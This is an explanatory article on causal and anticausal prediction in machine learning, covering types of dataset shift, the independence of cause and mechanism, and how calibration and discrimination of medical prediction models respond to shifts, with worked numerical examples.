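# Causal and anticausal prediction: using the direction of cause and effect to tell which distribution shifts matter

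## What is the difference between causal and anticausal prediction?

Causal prediction means predicting an effect from its cause, and anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effect. Estimating someone's risk of lung cancer from how much they smoke is causal prediction, while inferring an infection from a fever is anticausal. The same machine learning algorithm can usually make either kind of prediction. The difference matters when the data change after training, because the direction of prediction partly determines which changes make the predictor wrong.

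### Two ways to write the same data

A predictor takes an input X, such as one test result or the thousands of pixels in a photograph, and estimates a target Y. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the probability of each combination of input and target, while P(X) and P(Y) give the probability of each input and each target on its own. The conditional distribution P(Y|X), read "Y given X", gives the probability of each target value among cases with the same input, which is what a predictor has to get right. A domain is a setting with its own joint distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Engineers train a predictor on data from one or more source domains and use it in a target domain, where the joint distribution may differ.

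Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients for a disease, with these results:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The test result is the input X and the disease is the target Y. The chance that a random patient both has the disease and tests positive is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. One can reach that figure from the disease: 10% of patients have it, and 90% of those test positive. One can also reach it from the test: 18% of patients test positive, and 50% of those have the disease. Both products come to 9%, and the same holds for the other three cells:

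P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

This identity of probability theory holds for any two variables, so neither factorisation can fit the data better than the other, however much data there is.

Only P(Y) P(X|Y) follows the order of cause and effect here. One variable causes another if setting the value of the first, called an intervention, changes the second. Giving someone the disease makes a positive test much more likely, but changing the result on the lab report has no effect on the patient's illness. If C is the cause and E is the effect, the causal factorisation is P(C) P(E|C). The first factor, the cause distribution, is how often each value of the cause occurs. The second represents the mechanism, the process that produces the effect from the cause, as the distribution of the effect given the cause. In the clinic example, the mechanism includes every step from the infection to the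 line on the test strip.

Observational data alone do not show the direction of cause and effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of a reported correlation between storks and human births in European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and without further assumptions the data are compatible with all three explanations. Determining the direction requires another source, such as an experiment or an understanding of the subject.

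A predictor can work without information about causal direction while the distribution stays fixed. If a positive test at the clinic means a 50% chance of disease, a predictor that has learned this number will be right about the next thousand patients as well, whether the disease causes the test result or the reverse. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), the machine learning researcher Amos Storkey explains that if P(X) does not change, a model fitted directly to P(Y|X) can perform well even where Y causes X. He warns that this success does not indicate how well the model will perform after a shift.

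If the disease in the clinic example spreads until 30% of patients have it, and the test works as before, 1,000 patients will include 270 true positives and 70 false positives. A positive result then means a 79% chance of disease, up from 50%, and a negative result means a chance of about 4.5%, up from 1.2%. In the causal factorisation only P(Y) changes, since the test still detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, whereas in the other factorisation every number changes.

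Schölkopf describes the same pattern for weather stations, where altitude influences average temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude may be rather similar in both because the physics is the same. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature lacks this stability. This reasoning assumes that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism carry no information about each other and can change separately, an assumption that can fail.

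### Splicing and handwriting

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) defines the two directions in a simple setting with one cause C, one effect E and no hidden variable that influences both. The effect is E = φ(C, N), where φ is a function and N is noise, meaning everything else that affects E. Causal prediction uses the cause as the input X and the effect as the target Y, while anticausal prediction uses the effect as X and the cause as Y.

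Schölkopf and colleagues use gene splicing as an example of causal prediction. When a cell reads a gene, it makes an RNA copy, cuts out some stretches and joins up the rest. The task is to predict this splicing pattern from the genome sequence. The sequence is the cause, the pattern is the effect, and the cell's splicing machinery is the mechanism. Sequences differ statistically between species, but the researchers assume that the basic machinery has stayed stable through evolution. A predictor that captures how the machinery responds to a given sequence might therefore work for a species with quite different sequences. They hope this is so but do not test it.

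Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal prediction because the model predicts a cause from its effect. When someone intends to write a 7, that intention guides their hand and produces the image, so the label Y is the cause and the image X is the effect. The mechanism is P(X|Y), which describes how people draw each digit. The frequency of each digit, P(Y), may well differ between postcodes and prices even if the same people write both. This affects the right answer for an ambiguous scrawl, which is more likely to be a 7 where sevens are common.

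Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction ubiquitous in machine learning, though they acknowledge it may sound odd. Much medical diagnosis is anticausal because it infers diseases from the symptoms they cause. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of judging from a review whether its writer liked the product, which is anticausal because the writer's opinion produces the words.

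Some problems, such as fraud detection, are harder to classify. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) treats credit card fraud detection as causal because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) treats mobile phone fraud detection as anticausal because fraudsters and honest customers are two populations who use their phones differently. The direction depends largely on whether the label records who was using the account, which comes before the behaviour, or an investigator's verdict on the transactions, which comes after it.

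### Four kinds of shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. Four narrower terms cover most of the discussion.

Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how heavily, but someone whose habits stay the same has the same risk as before, if we ignore passive smoking and other complications, as Storkey does for illustration.

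Label shift means that P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Fawcett and Flach describe an epidemic in which an infection becomes more common, but infected people develop fever, coughing and weakness in the same proportions as before. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, prevalence shift or target shift.

Concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whatever the reason. For example, a flat of the same size on the same street sells for more than it did ten years ago, so a predictor trained on the old sales will underestimate its price. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term in this broad sense. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use it only for a change in the mechanism while the distribution of the cause stays the same.

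Mechanism shift means that P(E|C) changes, whether or not the cause distribution changes too. Fawcett and Flach allow for this in their epidemic example, where the organism may mutate and the proportions of the symptoms may then change. With more than two variables there are several mechanisms, and *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) models shift by listing those that may change and holding the rest fixed.

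These terms overlap. Covariate, label and concept shift are defined by how the distributions of X and Y change, without reference to causes, while a mechanism shift can't be defined without knowing which variable is the cause. The spread of a disease is a label shift and usually also a concept shift, because people with the same symptoms are now more likely to have the disease. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. If the animal causes the picture, as the digit causes its image, this is also a mechanism shift, because the way a cat produces a picture has changed. Both descriptions can be true, since a picture that clearly shows a cat has the same label in either style.

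Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid some of this overlap by defining covariate shift as occurring only in causal problems and label shift only in anticausal ones. This makes the link between the direction and the type of shift true by definition, even though it is a claim about the world that evidence could count against. Also, not every change fits one type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate and label shift as arguably the most popular assumptions, and includes the criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks.

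### How the idea developed

Fawcett and Flach drew this distinction in 2005, before the terms were in use, in a dispute over ROC graphs, which plot a classifier's hits against its false alarms. Critics had objected that these graphs cannot be trusted once the class proportions change. Fawcett and Flach replied that the objection applies mainly where the inputs cause the class. Where the class causes the inputs, they argued, the proportions can easily change while the graph stays valid.

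Storkey's 2009 chapter extended the idea from one evaluation method to dataset shift in general. He matched each common form of shift to a causal model of how the data arise. In the model for covariate shift, the inputs cause the target, while in the model for prior probability shift, the target causes the inputs.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues described causal and anticausal prediction under those names in a December 2011 working paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, which already used the splicing and handwriting examples. They presented the later version, the 2012 paper, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Edinburgh. They credit Storkey with the two basic cases, a changed input distribution in causal prediction and a changed target distribution in anticausal prediction. They add cases that need further assumptions, for instance that the noise changes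 while the function φ stays the same, and a hypothesis about when unlabelled data help learning, which they check against other groups' published results.

The paper, by its own account, "does not prove theorems" and aims at insight and connections. Its conclusions follow from the assumption that causes and mechanisms change separately, so how well they hold in a given case depends on how well that assumption holds.

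Whoever runs a predictor usually has to judge which kind of shift has occurred from the inputs alone, because the true targets arrive later or never. Suppose the clinic's share of positive tests rises from 18% to 34%. If the disease has spread to 30% of patients, a positive test now means a 79% chance of disease. If the disease is as rare as before but a faulty batch of tests is giving more healthy people false positives, the chance has fallen to 26%. If the clinic assumes covariate shift, it will keep telling patients who test positive that their chance is 50% in both cases.

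All three accounts fit the observed test results perfectly. Tasche (2023) states the general problem: many joint distributions are consistent with the same new inputs, so choosing between them requires a constraint from outside the data. People often take that constraint from causal direction, which typically leads them to assume either label shift or covariate shift. Whether causal direction deserves that role depends on whether it can tell us if the old predictor is still right when the inputs look different.

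## What does it mean for a cause and its mechanism to be independent?

We can use causal direction to judge whether an old predictor is still right only if the cause distribution, P(C), and the mechanism, P(E|C), are independent. This means that neither contains information about the other, and that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Schölkopf and colleagues put both conditions into one definition and treat the second as a consequence of the first. If the first holds, learning that one distribution has changed should not alter what we expect of the other.

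A cause and its mechanism can look independent in one domain even if they vary together across domains. Suppose 10% of patients at one clinic have the disease and the clinic's test detects 90% of them, while at another clinic 30% have it and the test detects 70%. At either clinic alone, the two numbers look unrelated. But if the pattern held across many clinics, the test would detect a smaller share of cases where prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) was higher, and a rise in prevalence would be a reason to expect a lower detection rate.

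*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes the change part of independence as a lack of influence, meaning that changing one mechanism does not change the others. This is a weaker condition, because mechanisms can still change together. Poor districts might have both more disease and cheaper tests, even though the disease does not affect the tests. A predictor that relies on the test staying the same will go wrong in such districts, whether or not prevalence influences test quality.

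### Two distributions and two variables

Both parts refer to independence between the distribution of C and the mechanism that produces E from C. C and E themselves can still be statistically dependent. In the original clinic example, 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy test positive, so the disease and the result depend strongly on each other. But the prevalence is independent of those two percentages. Someone who learns that one patient in ten has the disease learns nothing about how often the test detects it.

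In the other factorisation, P(E) alone determines P(C|E) for anyone who knows the test. Suppose a clinic uses this same test and 26% of its patients test positive. Since the test detects 90% of cases and gives false positives for 10% of healthy patients, the prevalence there must be 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 180 are then true positives and 80 are false positives, so a positive result means a 69% chance of disease.

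The part about change is the older idea. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the economists Trygve Haavelmo (1944) and John Aldrich (1989). Econometricians call a relationship autonomous if it continues to hold when other parts of the economy change. For example, an equation for household spending at each income level is autonomous if a tax cut changes people's incomes but not how much they spend at a given income. Schölkopf and colleagues also connect the assumption to exogeneity, another term from economics. C is exogenous if P(E|C) stays the same when the process that generates C changes.

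The information part is harder to define. Statistical independence applies to quantities that vary at random, but within one clinic the prevalence and the detection rate are fixed numbers. It isn't obvious what it would mean for one to contain no information about the other. Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx's 2006 answer was that the shortest description of the joint distribution should consist of separate descriptions of the cause distribution and the mechanism.

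### Measuring information by the length of a program

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008; journal version 2010), Janzing and Schölkopf build this proposal into a general theory of causal inference. They measure the length of a description by its Kolmogorov complexity K(s), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string of symbols s. The first thousand binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a thousand coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, so equations about K hold only up to a constant.

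Two strings x and y share information if the shortest program that produces both is shorter than the shortest programs for each combined. The amount they share is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K is the length of the shortest program. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. The match would suggest that they had communicated, unless the digits are those of π. In that case the strings share little information, despite being long and identical, because a short program can produce them.

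The complexity of a distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Up to a constant, the independence of cause and mechanism then becomes the equality in this line:

K(P(C,E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C|E))

The equality is an assumption about the world, and the inequality follows from it. Combining programs for P(E) and P(C|E) gives a program for the joint distribution, which can't be shorter than the shortest such program. Under the equality, the shortest description in the causal direction achieves this minimum length, so it is never longer than one in the reverse direction, apart from the constant.

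A counting argument shows why the reverse description is usually longer. Suppose there are 1,024 possible cause distributions and 1,024 possible mechanisms. Specifying the cause distribution takes 10 bits and specifying the mechanism takes another 10, for a total of 20. But P(E) and P(C|E) both depend on both choices, so each can take more than a million forms and need up to 20 bits. Describing them separately takes up to 40 bits, half of which are redundant. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the reverse description can't be more than twice as long, again up to a constant.

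They also give an example that shows which information the two parts share. In concrete terms, suppose a coin toss sets a machine to "short" or "long", and the machine then cuts a rod. The lengths follow a bell curve with average μ − λ on the short setting and μ + λ on the long setting, and spread σ on both. In the causal direction, describing the coin takes almost no information, and describing the machine takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ.

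In the reverse direction, describing the distribution of lengths already takes all three numbers. The probability that the machine was on "long", given the length of the rod, is an S-shaped curve determined by μ and the ratio λ/σ², which both follow from those numbers. If the length really determined the setting, it would be a strange coincidence for the curve to be centred exactly between the two averages and to have the right steepness. With any other centre or steepness, the lengths of the rods from each setting would no longer form a bell curve. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that this coincidence is enough to reject the reverse direction without examining the causal one. If both directions fail, they suspect a hidden common cause, a biased selection of data or a causal loop.

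No program can compute K for every string. We may find a short description of a string, but no general method can show that it is the shortest, so nobody can check the equality directly on real data.

Some difficulties would remain even if K were computable. The exact probability of heads for a real coin may have infinitely many digits with no pattern, which would give a simple coin infinite complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy, and admit that some unease about the concept remains. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) repeats the objection that nobody knows the joint distribution completely, which makes it hard to give the assumption empirical content.

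Estimates of P(C) and P(E|C) from data both depend on the same sample of causes, so they may share information even if the true distributions do not. Janzing and Schölkopf propose estimating the mechanism from a subsample that reveals little about the original cause distribution, for example one in which every value of the cause is equally common.

The equality is therefore more useful as a definition than as a test. A practical test has to replace K with something computable, which will detect only some kinds of shared information.

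### A worked example: squaring a number

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, provide a computable version for cases without noise, where the effect is an exact function of the cause. Suppose X causes Y through Y = f(X), where both variables lie between 0 and 1 and f rises from 0 to 1. The density p(x) shows how concentrated the values of X are around x, and the slope f′(x) shows how steep the function is there. If the distribution of X and the function are independent, there is no reason for X to be concentrated where the function is steep, or where it is flat. Daniušis and colleagues measure this with a covariance:

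Cov(log f′, p) = ∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx − ∫ log f′(x) dx

Both integrals average the logarithm of the slope over values of X from 0 to 1. The first gives more weight to values that occur often, while the second weights all values equally. If the covariance is zero, the density and the log slope are uncorrelated.

Suppose X is uniform on [0,1] and Y = X². The slope is 2x, and the density of X is 1 everywhere, so weighting by the density makes no difference. Both integrals equal ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31, and the covariance is 0.

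Suppose we now treat Y as the cause and X = √Y as the effect. The slope of the square root is 1/(2√y), and the density of Y is the same function. This is because Y is below y exactly when X is below √y, which has probability √y, and the density is the derivative of that probability. Values of Y are therefore concentrated near zero, where the square root is steepest. For example, a tenth of all values of X lie below 0.1, so a tenth of all values of Y lie below 0.01.

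The weighted average of the log slope is now ∫ −ln(2√y) × 1/(2√y) dy. Substituting y = x² turns this into ∫ −ln(2x) dx, which is 1 − ln 2. The unweighted average is ∫ −ln(2√y) dy = 1/2 − ln 2, which is 1/2 less than the weighted average.

| | X is the cause | Y is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Y = X² | X = √Y |
| Slope | 2x | 1/(2√y) |
| Density of the cause | 1 | 1/(2√y) |
| Weighted average of log slope | ln 2 − 1 | 1 − ln 2 |
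| Unweighted average of log slope | ln 2 − 1 | 1/2 − ln 2 |
| Covariance | 0 | 1/2 |

Daniušis and colleagues require both the function and its inverse to be smooth. This example doesn't strictly meet that condition, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero, but the integrals are still finite.

Their general result doesn't require X to be uniform. Whenever the forward covariance is zero, the backward one equals ∫ (g′(y) − 1) log g′(y) dy, where g is the inverse of f. Both factors are positive where the slope of g is above 1 and negative where it is below 1, so the integral can't be negative. It is zero only if the slope is 1 everywhere, which means that Y equals X. In that case the distribution of the effect contains no information about the function, and the method can't distinguish the directions.

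Another way to state the result is in terms of irregularity, or how far a distribution is from uniform. In the causal direction, the irregularity of the effect is the irregularity of the cause plus what the function adds. In the example, X is uniform, so its irregularity is zero, and squaring adds 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. If Y were the cause, its distribution would already have that irregularity, and the square root would have to cancel it exactly to make X uniform.

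All of this depends on the forward covariance being zero, which mathematics alone can't guarantee. Suppose X still causes Y through Y = X², but X has density 2x, so high values are more common. Y is then uniform, the forward covariance is 1/2 and the backward one is 0. Someone who applied the method to these data would wrongly conclude that Y causes X. Daniušis and colleagues call justifying the zero covariance "the most delicate part of our theory".

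### Evidence from many domains

Ordinary statistical independence becomes usable again with data from many clinics, because prevalence and test quality can vary between them. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) uses this to give the principle a statistical form. It begins with exchangeable data, where the order of the cases doesn't affect their probability. Patients at a clinic of unknown prevalence are exchangeable but not statistically independent. If the first ten are ill, the disease is probably common there, so the eleventh is more likely to be ill too.

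In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about infinite exchangeable sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. Any such sequence behaves as if someone first drew a probability θ at random and then drew each outcome independently with that probability. Guo and colleagues extend this to pairs of a cause and an effect. They add one condition: if we know the causes in the first n cases, the cause in the next case tells us nothing more about the first n effects. They prove that the probability of the data then has this form:

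P(c₁, e₁, …, c_N, e_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(eₙ|cₙ, ψ) p(cₙ|θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ determines the cause distribution and ψ determines the mechanism. The formula describes a process that, for each domain, draws θ from the distribution μ and separately draws ψ from the distribution ν, then uses both to generate every case in the domain. The two parameters are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. This also covers the part about change, because a domain with an unusual θ is no more likely than any other to have an unusual ψ.

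Guo and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who diagnoses patients from their symptoms. If we know one patient's symptom, another patient's symptom doesn't help us predict the first patient's diagnosis. Knowing the second patient's diagnosis as well would help, because it shows how this doctor responds to symptoms.

At a clinic where the disease causes the test result, the condition usually fails in the reverse direction. Suppose you have tested positive and want to know whether you are ill. Another patient's positive result is relevant because it suggests that the disease may be common at this clinic. Guo and colleagues used this difference between the directions to test for causal direction. In simulations of up to 4,000 domains with only two cases in each, the test's accuracy converged to 100%. They drew θ and ψ independently, however, so the simulations show that the test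 works where the principle holds, but not how often it holds.

The proof covers variables with a limited number of categories, and Guo and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to continuous ones. It also doesn't help find the causal direction in a single domain whose distribution never changes. In that case θ and ψ are constants, which are trivially independent, and the data fit either direction equally well.

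*Do Finetti* applies the same model to interventions. Guo and colleagues show that in exchangeable data, one patient's record can help predict what would happen if someone intervened on another patient, because both cases depend on the same unknown mechanism. If the distribution were fixed and known, the first patient's record would not help.

### Reasons to accept the assumption

The main argument for the assumption is that a law of nature does not depend on its input. A stone takes the same time to fall from a given height whether people mostly drop stones from tables or from towers. Schölkopf and colleagues find independence plausible for such mechanisms, and their splicing example relies on it.

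Janzing and Schölkopf make a similar argument about a source that produces values and a machine that processes them. P(C) describes the source and P(E|C) describes the machine. Neither design depends on the value being sent at any moment, so passing values from one to the other can't explain a similarity between the two descriptions. If the descriptions have a lot in common, something else must connect the source and the machine, such as an engineer who designed both.

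Schölkopf and von Kügelgen draw a parallel with the direction of time. When an ordered beam of light hits an object and scatters, the outgoing light contains information about the object's shape, but the incoming light does not. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so they don't explain this difference. The difference follows if we assume that the incoming beam (the cause) and the object (the mechanism) start out independent. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also say that algorithmic independence implies the second law of thermodynamics. This connects the assumption to a well-established regularity in physics, but gives less support for applying it to hospitals or markets, where people can adjust a mechanism to suit its inputs.

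None of these arguments proves that causes and mechanisms are independent. The example with density 2x breaks no rule of probability, and a person could easily build a machine that receives such inputs. Janzing and Schölkopf adopt independence as a "first principle". They consider deriving it from the idea that similarities need a causal explanation, but reject this as circular because their derivation of that idea already assumes independent mechanisms.

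This makes the principle hard to refute. If someone finds that a cause distribution and its mechanism share information, a defender can always suggest an undiscovered link between them. In practice, the principle is a default assumption. We make it when we know of nothing that connects the cause distribution to the mechanism, and drop it when we know of a connection. Its value then depends on how often it leads to correct predictions.

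The principle also does not imply that only one thing changes at a time. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state that claim separately, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of its causal factors. Independence supports this hypothesis if changes are rare. If prevalence and test quality change independently, each in one month out of ten, both change in the same month only about once in a hundred months. If each changes almost every month, they will usually change in the same month even though they are independent.

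Suppose the clinic's share of positive tests jumps from 18% to 34%. If spread of the disease and faults in the tests are both rare, the independence assumption makes it unlikely that both have happened at the same time.

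## Which shifts leave a predictor correct, and which do not?

A predictor estimates P(Y|X), so it stays correct after a shift if P(Y|X) stays the same. There are four cases, because either the cause distribution or the mechanism can change, and the prediction can run from cause to effect (causal) or from effect to cause (anticausal). P(Y|X) reliably stays the same in only one case, when the cause distribution changes and the prediction is causal.

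### The four cases

In causal prediction X is the cause, so the causal factorisation is P(X) P(Y|X). The second factor is the mechanism, which is also what the predictor estimates. P denotes the source distribution and P′ the target distribution. If only the distribution of the cause changes, the new joint distribution is P′(X) P(Y|X), and dividing by P′(X) gives the original P(Y|X). This is covariate shift. The derivation assumes that the mechanism has not changed. The independence assumption gives a reason to believe this, because it implies that a change in P(X) is not evidence of a change in P(Y|X).

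If the mechanism changes instead, P(Y|X) changes by definition. Suppose a new drug halves the chance that high blood pressure leads to a stroke without lowering the blood pressure itself. A model that predicts strokes from blood pressure will now overestimate the risk, even though the blood pressure readings have not changed.

In anticausal prediction the causal factorisation is P(Y) P(X|Y), and neither factor is what the predictor estimates. Bayes' rule connects them:

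P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

Since P(Y) appears on the right, a change in how common the target is changes the correct prediction even if the mechanism P(X|Y) has not changed at all. For a target with two values the effect is easiest to see in odds, the probability of Y = 1 divided by the probability of Y = 0. The mechanism is the same before and after, so it cancels:

new odds given X = old odds given X × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

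If a disease falls from 10% of patients to 1%, the overall odds of disease go from 1:9 to 1:99, and the odds for every patient shrink by a factor of 11. Where the correct prediction was 50%, it is now 8.3%, and where it was 99%, it is now 90%. A correct prediction of 100% stays at 100%. Label shift therefore leaves a predictor correct when the input determines the label, as a clear photograph of a cat does.

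The same thing happens with numerical targets. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example X = Y + N, where the target Y and the noise N are both uniformly distributed. Suppose a gauge adds an error between 0 and 0.5 to the true value, and the true values in the training data range from 0 to 1. A reading of 1.25 then means the true value is between 0.75 and 1, with an average of 0.875. If the true values later range from 0 to 2, the same reading from the same gauge means the true value is between 0.75 and 1.25, with an average of 1.

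In the last case, the mechanism of an anticausal problem changes, for example because a batch of tests is faulty. This changes P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) changes with it.

| Direction | What changes | Type of shift | Distribution of inputs | Old predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Cause distribution | Covariate shift | Changes | Still correct |
| Causal | Mechanism | Mechanism shift | Stays the same | Wrong |
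| Anticausal | Cause distribution | Label shift | Changes | Wrong |
| Anticausal | Mechanism | Mechanism shift | Changes | Wrong |

The anticausal rows follow from a general result. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that if either P(C) or P(E|C) changes, then both P(E) and P(C|E) change. Their proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Effects would cancel in P(E), for example, if the clinic's test started to detect 72% of cases instead of 90% and its false positive rate rose from 10% to 12%. The share of positive results would stay at 18%, but the chance of disease given a positive result would fall from 50% to 40%.

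The fourth column matters to anyone who monitors a predictor by watching its inputs. In causal prediction, a change in the distribution of the inputs leaves P(Y|X) the same, and a change in P(Y|X) does not show up in the inputs. In anticausal prediction, a change in either P(Y) or P(X|Y) alters P(Y|X), but it normally shows up in the inputs too. An alarm on the inputs is therefore much more informative in anticausal prediction, while in causal prediction the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the predictor is still correct.

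Even when P(Y|X) stays correct after a shift, a model that approximates it may not. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common. Suppose Y = X² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares line is X − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At X = 2 it gives 1.83 instead of 4, although the relationship between X and Y has not changed.

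### One set of training data, two answers

In the clinic's original numbers, Y = 1 for 10% of people, X = 1 for 18%, and half of those with X = 1 have Y = 1. The same numbers could describe the guests at a large wedding, where X = 1 means that a guest ate a contaminated dish and Y = 1 means that the guest fell ill.

In a new domain, only 10.8% of people have X = 1, and nobody yet knows their Y. We assume the mechanism has not changed.

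If X causes Y, fewer guests ate the dish at the second wedding. The dish is as harmful as before, so the 50% stands.

Suppose Y, the disease, causes X, the test result, and fewer patients test positive. The test still detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, so the share of positives is 0.10 + 0.80 × prevalence. If that share is 0.108, the prevalence has fallen to 1%, and the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease is 0.009/0.108, or 8.3%. Estimating the new prevalence is harder when the inputs are images or long records.

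| Per 10,000 people | Training data | New domain if X causes Y | New domain if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 900 | 540 | 90 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 900 | 540 | 990 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 100 | 109 | 10 |
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 8,100 | 8,811 | 8,910 |
| Chance of Y = 1 when X = 1 | 50% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Chance of Y = 1 when X = 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

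The old predictor leads us to expect 649 cases among 10,000 people in both new domains. That is correct at the wedding, but the clinic has only 100 cases, so the predictor overestimates the number there more than sixfold.

### Which measure of performance moves

Sensitivity and specificity, in the last two rows of the table, show the opposite pattern. Sensitivity is the share of people with Y = 1 who have X = 1, and specificity is the share of people with Y = 0 who have X = 0. Both depend only on P(X|Y), which is the mechanism at the clinic, so they stay at 0.90 there. At the wedding, P(X|Y) depends on both P(X) and P(Y|X). Fewer guests ate the dish, so a larger share of the illness comes from other sources (109 of the 649 cases, up from 100 of 1,000). Sensitivity therefore falls to 0.83, while specificity rises to 0.94. An evaluator who saw only the drop in sensitivity might conclude that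 the predictor had deteriorated, though every probability it gives is still correct.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this into a general account for medicine. Case-mix means the kinds of patients a practice or hospital sees, and van Amsterdam defines a shift in it as a change in the distribution of the cause. He compares two properties of a predictor, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, so that one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% has the outcome. Discrimination is how well the predictor separates people with the outcome from people without it. Sensitivity and specificity measure discrimination at one threshold, and the AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures it over all thresholds. The AUC equals the chance that a random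 person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, counting ties as half.

Prognosis, which predicts a future outcome from a patient's present characteristics, is often causal, whereas diagnosis is often anticausal. When the case-mix shifts, a prognostic model should therefore stay calibrated while its discrimination changes, and a diagnostic model should keep its discrimination while its calibration changes.

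Van Amsterdam proves the part of each claim about what stays the same. By the first theorem, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only P(X) changes, provided that every kind of input in the new domain also appeared in the training data. By the second, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same when only P(Y) changes. The second result holds for any model because these metrics depend only on how the scores are distributed among people with the outcome and among people without it. The first result requires perfect calibration. If a model overestimates risk for elderly patients and is right for everyone else, its average calibration will get worse in a clinic with more elderly patients, even though P(Y|X) is the same.

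The other measure need not change noticeably. With a single yes-or-no input, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. At the second wedding these move in opposite directions, so the AUC falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Van Amsterdam notes that one can construct cases where the AUC doesn't change at all. It can also improve if the new patients' risks lie further from 50%.

Van Amsterdam illustrates the pattern with simulated data from a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital, and the results match the theorems. He then tests it on data from a published review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. For 342 models, the review included the AUC from the original study and from at least one external validation (a later test on other patients), with 1,170 validations in total. He measured how far each AUC had moved, relative to its original distance from 0.5,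 the value for guessing. The variance of these changes was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

That result is in the predicted direction, but it rests on few data. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. Many validations tested the same model, so they are not independent, and a difference in study size could also make one group's AUCs vary more. The review contained no calibration figures, so the half of the prediction about calibration remains untested here. Van Amsterdam adds that equating diagnosis with anticausal prediction may be too crude, since many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age. The sensitivity of real tests also often varies with prevalence.

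If a model's calibration and discrimination both hold up in a new hospital, van Amsterdam reads this as a sign that the new hospital's patients were much like the old ones. If only one measure changes, there was a real shift and the model behaved as its causal direction predicts. By the same reasoning, a changed AUC is no reason to refit a prognostic model, whereas a diagnostic model probably needs recalibrating in each new setting.

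### What the direction leaves open

All of this applies once we know which of the two things has changed. We can't infer that from the independence assumption, which means that one can change without the other, but not which one will change. It also doesn't imply that mechanisms never change.

The fall in the clinic's share of positive tests to 10.8% is as ambiguous as the earlier rise to 34%, even though we know the causal direction. If the disease is as common as before, a better test with a false positive rate of 2% instead of 10% would also give a share of 10.8%, but a positive result would then mean an 83% chance of disease instead of 8.3%. If the detection rate can change as well, the observed share is consistent with any chance of disease from 0 to 93% after a positive result.

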